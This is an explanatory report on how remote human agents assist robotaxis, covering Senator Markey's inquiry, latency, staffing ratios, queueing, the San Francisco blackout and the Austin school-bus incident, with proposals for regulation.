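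Tesla's agents can drive the car themselves, but only as a last resort. They may take over when it is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The software first checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle. Tesla allows this so that an agent can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew. But 10 mph is fast enough to injure a pedestrian, and the agent can see the surroundings only through the cameras.

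The table draws on the letters and on the follow-up answers that Markey's office collected.

| Company | Direct control | Where agents work | Licence | Shifts | Drug and alcohol tests | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | 12 hours | At hiring, then on suspicion | Not stated |
| May Mobility | None | Michigan | US | 7¾ hours | Not stated; questionnaire before each shift | After poor handling of a request |
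| Motional | None | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | Not stated | On signs of impairment | Regular |
| Nuro | None | US | US | Not stated | Regular drug tests | Not stated |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for 3 years | 7½ hours of active work | At hiring, at random, after accidents, on suspicion | When an audit finds a gap |
| Waymo | Prompts at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | Typically 9 hours | At hiring, at random, on suspicion | Every six months |
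| Zoox | None | US | US | Not stated | At hiring | When tools or service areas change |

### Why delay matters more for driving than for advice

A remote driver always sees the road slightly late because the camera image takes time to reach the control room. The driver then needs time to react, and the command takes time to travel back to the car. At 30 mph, a car covers about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. A driver who notices the car drifting is correcting for where it was a moment ago, and may easily steer too far and have to correct again.

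On this point, Markey's letter cites a 2019 simulator study in which Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive with different amounts of delay. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. Markey's office later wrote that such a delay "can make remote driving dangerous", a stronger claim than the simulator results can support. Speed limits on remote movement restrict how far a car travels during a delay. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at Tesla's top remote speed of 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph.

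| Company | Reported one-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 typically, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US agents, 250 for agents in the Philippines (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

The figures are hard to compare because some are typical values and others are worst cases. They also cover only transmission, a small part of an exchange that takes seconds. If a Waymo agent needs five seconds in all, the 200 milliseconds or so that working from the Philippines adds to the round trip is 4% of that time. The street may well change during those five seconds whether the agent is in Arizona or the Philippines, and the car has to detect the change. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established how much delay would make advice dangerous.

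The same connection would be a serious handicap for remote driving. Someone driving a Waymo car from the Philippines would be about half a second behind events, even before adding their reaction time. Waymo's agents do not drive the cars remotely. Tesla's agents sometimes do, so Tesla's delay figure would be the most informative, but the company did not give one.

Waymo and Markey also disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. Both are probably right. Light in an optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 km between the Philippines and the western United States, which would account for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Within one country,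 the effect of distance is too small to stand out from other causes of delay.

### Who the agents are

Companies look for different backgrounds in remote agents. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers, and Tesla prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing or in vehicles. May Mobility favours applicants with experience of automated vehicles and a degree in a related field, which is closer to the technical education that Germany requires of supervisors. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition and wants a five-year clean driving record. Its agents in the Philippines work for outside vendors, under Waymo's supervision, and must have upper-intermediate English.

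Training at Motional takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and work under supervision. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations, then assist real vehicles on private roads and later on public ones. Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events and must pass a separate test for each kind of request. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate and must retrain before handling live requests again.

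Waymo judges its agents on how quickly and how accurately they handle requests, and Motional also measures time. Speed matters when a car is holding up traffic, but agents judged on it may answer before looking properly, particularly near the end of a long shift. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days in a row, whereas May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies gave error rates by hour of shift, so it is hard to tell how much the longer hours reduce accuracy.

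Every three months, Waymo randomly picks 45% of its agents for a drug and alcohol test. If each draw is independent, about one agent in eleven would go a whole year without a random test. Even so, this is a firmer commitment than most of the other companies gave. At May Mobility, agents declare before each shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work.

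### Undisclosed request rates

Markey's main complaint is that no company would disclose how often its agents help. Aurora answered that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that companies measure it in different ways, so the numbers could be misleading. Waymo called the data a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the system resolves most of them itself. Waymo did say that requests per mile have fallen over time, but gave no figure.

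Waymo has a point about the raw number of requests, since a cautious system that sends many unnecessary ones could be safer than one that sends few. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would not count requests that left the plan unchanged.

Without such figures, outsiders have to rely on fragmentary evidence. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote worker who told Reuters in 2021 about stepping in roughly 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements (times when the automated driving system was switched off) in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two numbers may be counts of different things. Both are also too old to describe the present service, but no newer figures have replaced them.

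The companies disclosed a little more about crashes. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo and Zoox pointed to the crash reports they submit to NHTSA, and they do not ask the agency to keep the descriptions in those reports confidential. Crash reports would not show how often the system rejected an agent's bad advice, which would be the best evidence of whether the check works.

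### Agents in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and no other company in the investigation uses agents abroad. Markey objects to the longer delay. He also warns that foreign data-protection and security laws may apply there, and that hostile actors could seize a control centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles.

The takeover scenario depends on remote agents being able to steer the cars, which Waymo says they cannot do. If the system works as the company describes, an intruder could not steer a car into a crowd, but might be able to send cars the wrong way or leave many of them waiting for answers. Waymo also encrypts the connection, requires a physical security key or similar device to log in, and can move the work to another centre. The threat of mass disruption is still worth taking seriously, but a centre in Michigan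 would face it too.

Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey argues are no substitute for passing an American test. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules. An American licence is not ideal evidence that an agent knows those rules either, since someone who passed the test in Michigan may be advising a car in Los Angeles. Motional has made exceptions for a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, which is sensible because the job does not require them to operate pedals. Testing agents on the rules of each city where their advice will be used would probably be more useful than requiring a licence from any one place.

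Waymo's strongest answer to these criticisms is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. The auditors examined how Waymo trains its agents and whether their work counts as assistance rather than driving, and they spent several days at one of the control centres. According to Waymo's letter, they confirmed that the company follows the industry's best practice on remote assistance.

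The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, published that best practice in 2023. Aurora led the work on its definitions. It distinguishes advising a vehicle from driving it, much as California's rules do, and covers training and how to respond to a request. In his letter, Markey criticises it for failing to identify the risks that assistance could introduce.

The audit is therefore good evidence that Waymo has proper procedures and follows them. But it measured the company against a standard the industry wrote for itself, and Waymo's summary includes no error rate for agents in either country.

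### Rules on remote staff

California regulates this work more extensively than most places. Under the California DMV text, a company that wants to run vehicles without a driver must report its average and maximum delays and explain how it tested that its operations can cope with them. The department can therefore obtain figures that Markey could not. The company must also explain how it assigns requests and decides how many agents to have on duty, and it may give agents only the kinds of request they are certified to handle.

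The requirements for remote drivers are stricter. They need a personal permit, and the company must describe which tasks they will perform and in what circumstances, and assess the risk of fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the same working-hour limits as drivers in the cab and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. The text contains no such testing requirement for remote assistants.

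A new California law, SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2028. It will require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence of the right class that is valid for driving in California, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Companies will also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once, and enough staff to respond immediately.

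A statement from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, shows that an earlier version would have applied the location rule to remote assistants too. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated two very different jobs alike. The final text limits the rule to remote drivers, although the legislature still declares in its introductory findings that anyone "providing remote input" to a moving vehicle must be in the country. Waymo can therefore keep its agents in the Philippines as long as they only give advice. Its 2 mph tool might count as remote driving, but the agents trained to use it are all in the United States.

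Whether a remote agent's work counts as advice or driving now determines where a company can hire, so companies will have an incentive to describe as much of the work as possible as advice. The DMV will need to look at what an agent's tools can make a car do, whatever the company calls the job.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving. An ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 allows a person in a control station to drive a vehicle with nobody in it on public roads in approved areas, for a five-year trial period. Unlike a technical supervisor, the remote driver performs the whole driving task and has a driver's legal duties, so the vehicle does not need an automated driving system.

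The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no general US federal standard for remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception, because an earlier NHTSA exemption for demonstrating its vehicles expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. After the investigation, Markey asked NHTSA to examine practices across the industry, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for agents' location, qualifications and delay.

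Other federal work since then has focused on the vehicles. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing requirements for how they behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The same month Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to stop self-driving vehicles from impeding emergency crews, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

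## How many vehicles can one remote agent look after?

In February 2026, by Waymo's count, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent.

The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, so fewer were free for ordinary requests, and some of the 3,000 cars were charging or in for repair. The 70 are also only the people at their desks at one time. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, so 70 desks need around 300 agents, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

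The ratio has probably changed since then. According to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), Waymo served six cities in February and 13 metropolitan areas by September. The company also told Senator Markey that it expected its cars to request help less often per mile and would adjust its staffing accordingly.

### Why the ratio does not measure autonomy

Human Progress (2026), a website run by the Cato Institute, republished a newsletter commentary that treats the ratio as "hard data" against the idea that robotaxis are remote-controlled cars. The commentary is right on that narrow point. Waymo reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week in its letter to Senator Markey, or about 340 miles driven every hour for each agent on duty. Even without pausing, an agent could give each mile less than 11 seconds of attention. A mile in city traffic takes several minutes, so agents can't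 be steering these cars remotely for more than a small part of the trip.

The commentary also ranks companies by their ratios, which doesn't work without knowing how often the cars need help. An agent covering 43 cars handles fewer than two requests an hour if each car needs an answer once a day, but 86 an hour if each car needs one every half hour. The second system is far more dependent on people, but both companies would report a ratio of 1 to 43. A company can also improve its ratio by employing fewer agents and letting its cars wait longer.

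None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose its request rate. Waymo must have the figure, because it said in its letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day and combines them with forecasts of trips and mileage to decide how many agents it needs.

### Ratios in China

China's national guidelines require at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Under the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a "fully autonomous" taxi may run with a remote safety officer instead of one on board if the city government agrees. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

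The guidelines still require an officer on board a "highly autonomous" taxi, which means Level 4 in the Chinese classification. Read literally, they limit the remote option to Level 5 cars, which do not exist. Chinese cities have evidently applied the text more loosely, since Level 4 taxis already run there with nobody in the front seats.

A remote safety officer also does a different job from a Waymo agent. In its notes to a draft operating standard, the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025), a research institute under the transport ministry, says the officer watches the vehicle and its surroundings during normal running. The officer also reports any problem and, depending on how serious it is, takes over the vehicle manually or pulls it over. One person can only watch a few screens properly, so a limit of three vehicles is easier to understand for this job than for answering occasional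 questions.

Chinese companies nevertheless report much higher numbers.

| Company or rule | Vehicles per remote worker | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Ministry of Transport, 2023 | 3 at most | Remote safety officers for driverless taxis |
| WeRide, 2024 | 10 | Remote assistance |
| WeRide, with its 2025 results | 40 | Remote assistance |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20, with a target of 30 by the end of the year | Remote operators |
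| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet, per agent on duty |

WeRide attributes its change from 10 to 40 to a better remote assistance system and to software that resolves more unusual situations by itself. The Pony.ai figures are second-hand, from the commentary that Human Progress republished. In Pony AI's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said the ratio for remote and ground staff had "improved significantly" but gave no figure in the prepared remarks.

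WeRide's figure of 40 vehicles per worker appears to conflict with the legal maximum of three. The commentary says China has loosened the requirement but doesn't identify a new rule. WeRide may also be counting only the people who answer requests, not others who watch the cars. The published figures don't resolve the discrepancy, and they are a poor basis for comparing WeRide with Waymo.

### Fan-out

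Researchers who study how people control robots have a standard way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University introduced the measure, called *fan-out*, in 2003. It uses two times. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work unaided before it needs a person, and *interaction time* is how long the person then spends on it. In its usual form the calculation is:

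fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a car drives for 30 minutes between requests (the neglect time) and each answer takes 30 seconds (the interaction time), the fan-out is 30.5 minutes divided by half a minute, or 61 cars. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time almost doubles the fan-out, so companies invest in better tools for agents as well as in better driving.

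Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that each car asks for help just as the agent finishes with the last one. In practice, requests overlap and some cars have to wait. The agent also needs time to work out what is happening in an unfamiliar street, so an estimate that counts only the time spent entering an answer will be too high.

In a 2008 study of people supervising simulated unmanned aircraft, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added three kinds of waiting to the fan-out formula: time in the queue, time the operator needed to reorient, and time lost because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention. The estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, and delays in noticing caused most of the loss. Even with a system that acted by itself unless the operator objected, the estimate fell by 36%.

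Waymo's arrangement avoids part of this problem because the car sends the request and software assigns it to an agent, so nobody has to notice a stopped car among 43 others. The agent still needs time to reorient, probably more than in the aircraft study, since they may never have seen that street before.

### Queueing

Waymo's agents work from a common pool, so the useful question is how many the whole pool needs. Telephone companies faced the same problem a century ago, and the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics for them. The starting point is a multiplication:

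agents kept busy = requests per second × seconds per request

These numbers are assumptions for illustration, since the real ones are secret. Say 2,000 cars are active, each needs an answer every 30 minutes, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet then produces 2,000 requests every 30 minutes, or about 1.1 a second. At 30 seconds each, those requests keep about 33 agents busy on average. With 70 on duty, slightly more than half are typically free, and a car almost never waits.

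Cutting the pool to 34 agents would leave just enough to handle the average load. But requests arrive unevenly, and with so little spare capacity, each small burst leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear. Erlang's formulas give an average wait of about 40 seconds with 34 agents, which is longer than it takes to answer a request. With 40 agents, the average wait is under a second. Adding a few agents greatly shortens waits when the pool is near its limit, but has little effect once there is some spare capacity.

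When requests are independent, large fleets need fewer reserve agents per vehicle, because random bursts of requests grow only with the square root of the workload. A fleet ten times the size needs ten times as many agents to cover its average load, but only about three times as many in reserve. Part of the rise in companies' vehicle-to-agent ratios could therefore come from fleet growth rather than better driving.

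If every car in the example suddenly needs help three times as often, the fleet sends about 3.3 requests a second, enough to keep 100 agents busy. The 70 on duty can answer only 2.3 a second, so the queue at first grows by about one car every second. The growth slows as the queue lengthens, because a waiting car does not send a second request, and after five minutes about 210 cars are waiting.

The queue would level off at about 530 cars, each waiting nearly four minutes for an answer. If demand rose tenfold instead, about 1,500 of the 2,000 cars would be stopped, each waiting around 11 minutes, even with every agent constantly busy and every car working as designed.

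### How hard an agent can work

People can't answer at the same speed and quality all day, though the calculations assume that agents can. In the best-known study of this limit, published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The researchers concluded that performance is likely to deteriorate once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

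If agents can be busy at most 70% of the time, the example's 33 agents' worth of work requires about 48 agents. The number of missiles is less relevant, because the participants had to track them all at once, whereas a Waymo agent sees one car at a time. The limit on busy time seems more likely to apply to remote agents, but redirecting missiles is not much like judging whether a van is about to move, and the companies' letters to Markey contain no comparable measurements for their own agents.

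Waymo has a programme that assesses agents for "cognitive overload", and agents who feel tired can log out at any time. Software then removes them from the pool and reassigns their work. This rule is humane and probably safe, but it means the pool can shrink on the days when requests are heaviest, so a company that uses it needs more agents in reserve.

### Why many requests arrive at once

An average ratio of vehicles to agents works as long as the cars' problems are unrelated. A double-parked van in Phoenix doesn't make a street party in Atlanta more likely, so when one city is busy, another is usually quiet, and the same agents can serve both.

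A power cut, flood or earthquake affects hundreds of cars within minutes, and they all need help with the same problem. Cars that stop then get in the way of other cars, which need help too. A company could have ample staff on 364 days of the year and still fail badly on the other. Faults in the company's own systems can have the same effect. On 31 March 2026, a system failure at Baidu caused nearly 100 robotaxis to stall in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026). Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, and China suspended new robotaxi licences afterwards, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

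### The San Francisco blackout

The clearest example so far began on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Traffic lights failed across a wide area. Fortune described Waymo cars stopping at the affected junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the junction. One resident counted five crowded around a single set of lights.

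Waymo's system treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but it sometimes also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it had caused no trouble in smaller outages. This time, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The requests came in a "concentrated spike", a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets already jammed.

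*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials, citing Waymo's data, later counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead wrote that over 1,500 *robotaxis* stalled, almost certainly confusing stops with vehicles. Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city at the time, so many must have stopped more than once. If all the long stops happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed.

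In at least 63 of the long stops, or about 4%, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Firefighters or police officers moved the car themselves in at least two of those. In the rest, the car eventually got going again or pulled over. SFCTA reported that some Waymo cars had by then delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

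Calling the company did not help much. The city's dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This is a serious weakness in the design, because emergency crews are most likely to need the hotline when cars are blocking streets, which is also when the company's staff are busiest. The hotline should therefore have separate staff.

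The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo paused its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure". In his view, the problem was that the company could not deal with so many requests at once, not that the cars' software had failed. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The queueing example supports his point about timing, since if demand triples and a manager takes ten minutes to decide, more than 300 cars are already waiting.

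Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He argued that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause much longer delays than a shortage of agents alone, though he labelled the idea speculation. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering the car at the back of a jam first doesn't help, because that car can't move until the one in front does. An agent who sees one car at a time would have no way of knowing that.

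How much each cause contributed remains unclear. When California's utilities regulator asked in January how many cars had stalled and when, Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised for the disruption but would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of agents to vehicles was, or when it would have more capacity.

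### What Waymo changed

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power, so a car there can cross at a dark signal without asking a remote agent. Hiring enough agents to handle the spike would hardly have been practical. In the queueing model's worked example, a tenfold rise in requests would require more than 330 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

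The drawback is that the cars lose a second opinion in the conditions where Waymo originally thought they might need one. A dark junction full of frustrated drivers is harder to cross than an ordinary four-way stop. The change also solves only the problem of dark signals. A message about the power supply would not help the cars deal with the rubble, crowds and leaking water mains that an earthquake could put in their way.

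The company also gave its hotline staff more training, set up a system for prioritizing problems, and promised to keep a line of communication open during large events. These steps address the delays emergency crews complained about, but Waymo has not since published response times that would show whether they work.

Pony.ai tries to prevent a surge. According to Pony AI's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its dispatch system staggers cars when many are heading the same way, so that they don't all reach a junction together, and warns the rest of the fleet if a road is blocked. Smith found this kind of coordination missing in San Francisco, but Pony.ai's description comes from a presentation to investors and includes no test results.

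### Legal ratios or response times

A regulator who wants to prevent another such evening could fix the number of vehicles per agent, as China's guidelines do, or limit how long anyone waits for an answer.

A ratio is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the people in the control room. A strict ratio also provides a large reserve of staff. With 2,000 active cars and the Chinese limit of three cars per person, a company would need 667 people on duty, enough to handle 20 times the normal demand in the worked example. But the company would have to pay for that reserve every hour of the year, and the requirement would not fall as its cars improved. For Waymo's February fleet, the same limit would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. A looser limit, such as 40 cars per person, would have roughly matched Waymo's existing staffing.

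A response-time standard limits how long a robotaxi waits for help, which is what matters to a bus driver stuck behind it. The company can meet the standard with more agents, better software or fewer cars on the road. California's April 2026 rules require companies to answer telephone calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold waited more than 100 times as long. The rules set no such limit for requests from the cars themselves.

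If a company has to answer 95% of requests within a time limit, measured over a month, it might still pass after failing completely for six hours, because six hours is less than 1% of the month. The standard would therefore have to apply to each hour, or to the worst hour. It would also have to count wrong answers, so that companies gained nothing from hasty ones. To check any of this, the regulator would need the company's logs, which are the records companies have been least willing to share.

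On balance, a response-time limit seems better for companies whose agents only answer requests, and a ratio better where the law expects a person to watch the vehicles continuously. Neither ensures that a company can cope with a disaster it has not yet experienced, so a regulator could also require the company to simulate a citywide blackout and show how long its queue becomes. It could also require the company to take cars off the road when its agents cannot keep up. Zoox already does something similar by monitoring in real time how busy its agents are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more agents, move requests to another centre or offer fewer robotaxis to passengers.

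## When does human help go wrong?

A remote agent can give the wrong answer even with a good connection and a short queue. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

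The details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The Waymo car was correct to stop for the bus, and was the first vehicle to do so. Four others drove past before the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car through. Most of the drivers on that street did no better than the agent, but the agent's help led the Waymo car to pass the bus illegally.

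The system then accepted the answer. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had said their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim may still be true for advice that would cause a collision. The road past the bus was probably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so neither the distance to the Philippines nor a Philippine driving licence explains the mistake. Markey's office also suggested that a slow connection might have shown the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because the delay is normally a fraction of a second and a stop arm stays out for much longer. It was daylight and the weather was clear. A rule about where agents work would not have prevented this mistake, though one case can't show that agents abroad are equally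 accurate.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent said "No". The question had two parts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either. Traffic was also still moving past the bus, which may have suggested that the signals were off.

The board has not yet published a probable cause. It has since added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. NHTSA is examining why most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo's software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations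 since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The software fix addressed a fault in which cars moved off without advice from an agent, so it would not necessarily have stopped the car on 12 January.

### Watching for rare events

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which Royal Air Force personnel watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

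A 2013 experiment by Mary Cummings and colleagues was closer to control-room work. Thirty people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the vehicles needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. Even four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. At least one of them did well by regularly switching attention back to the screen, which works if a problem can safely go unnoticed until the next look.

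A safety driver failed to prevent the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. The NTSB concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber's weak supervision of its drivers had contributed to the crash. Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one some months earlier.

This research applies most directly to jobs like that of the Chinese remote safety officer. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) raises the related concern that someone monitoring an entire fleet may not know enough about any one vehicle to intervene in its movement. Waymo's agents avoid most of this problem because they only respond to requests, but they start each one without having seen what led up to it.

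### Joining a scene midway

*Situational awareness* means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver builds it up while driving, but an agent who joins after the bus has stopped has not seen it slow down or open its doors.

In a 2017 study, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people take to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Longer clips made the placements more accurate, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

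In the few seconds a Waymo agent usually takes to respond, the agent may be able to see that a van has blocked a street, but probably can't judge whether a gap in fast traffic is safe. It therefore makes sense that Waymo's system, not the agent, decides when to carry out a suggested manoeuvre.

A remote agent also has a narrower view than a driver. Motional's agents have the exterior cameras and sensors but no picture or sound from the cabin, so they would not hear a passenger shout that there are children in the road. Experiments on restricted views tend to be small. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* tested 15 licensed drivers, who took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot because it limits what the user can see. Some of the alarms that prompted them were false. An earlier version found no significant effect of heavy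 rain, but its seven participants were too few to rule one out.

A car could help an agent catch up by explaining why it has stopped. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* included an online test in which 100 people watched replays of real driving in Las Vegas. The researchers froze each replay and asked what was going on. They found that explanations helped people understand how the car worked. But an explanation might also persuade an agent to accept the system's mistake.

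### Trusting the machine's question

People who use a generally reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a habit known as *automation bias*. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flying task, giving some of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it about 65% of the time, although their other instruments showed that it was wrong.

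A remote agent faces a similar risk, because the system determines both when to send a question and what it is about. If a car sends a question about whether a lane is closed, the agent may look carefully at the lane and miss a firefighter waving on the pavement.

However, automation bias doesn't explain the Austin mistake very well. The question suggested a school bus with active signals, so an agent who went along with it would have said "Yes".

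Research on rare targets may fit better. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked a dozen people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided more quickly that no tool was there.

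If Waymo's cars send the same question about parked buses, empty buses and yellow lorries, "No" would nearly always be right, and an agent could start giving that answer almost automatically. Waymo's cars send requests even when the system could confidently carry on, which might make this worse by adding many easy questions. This is a guess, since Waymo has not published how often "Yes" is the correct answer.

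### Fatigue and hurry

Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared tiredness with drunkenness in a 1997 experiment. Forty people repeatedly took a hand-eye coordination test during 28 hours awake and, on a separate occasion, while drinking alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in many countries.

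An agent who gets up at 2 p.m. for a shift from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours when it ends. A drug and alcohol test would not detect the agent's fatigue. Aurora, which uses 12-hour shifts, gives its agents fatigue training, lets them report tiredness without punishment, and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks. These precautions are reasonable, but the experiment suggests that a shorter night shift would help more.

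Human help can also go wrong when agents hurry, and how much they hurry depends partly on their tools. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people helped simulated cars through roadworks, with up to four requests open at once. They tried three methods: planning a path, guiding the car's trajectory and setting waypoints. They preferred planning a path and resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. An awkward tool will therefore lengthen queues and put agents under more pressure to answer quickly. But the number of requests an agent resolves doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

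### Safeguards and their cost

No company has published how much delay each safeguard adds. The estimates below use the earlier queueing example, in which 30-second answers keep about 33 of 70 agents busy.

| Safeguard | Extra wait for the car | Extra agents kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| A menu of answers, including "cannot tell" | A second or two | About 2 |
| A second agent for every request, asked at the same time | Until the slower agent answers | 33 |
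| A second agent for one request in 20 | The same, but only for those requests | Fewer than 2 |
| The first agent watches for 15 seconds after answering | None, unless a queue forms | About 17 |
| The system weighs the answer against its own evidence | Almost none | None, unless it asks again |
| The car waits until the doubt clears | As long as the bus stands there | None |

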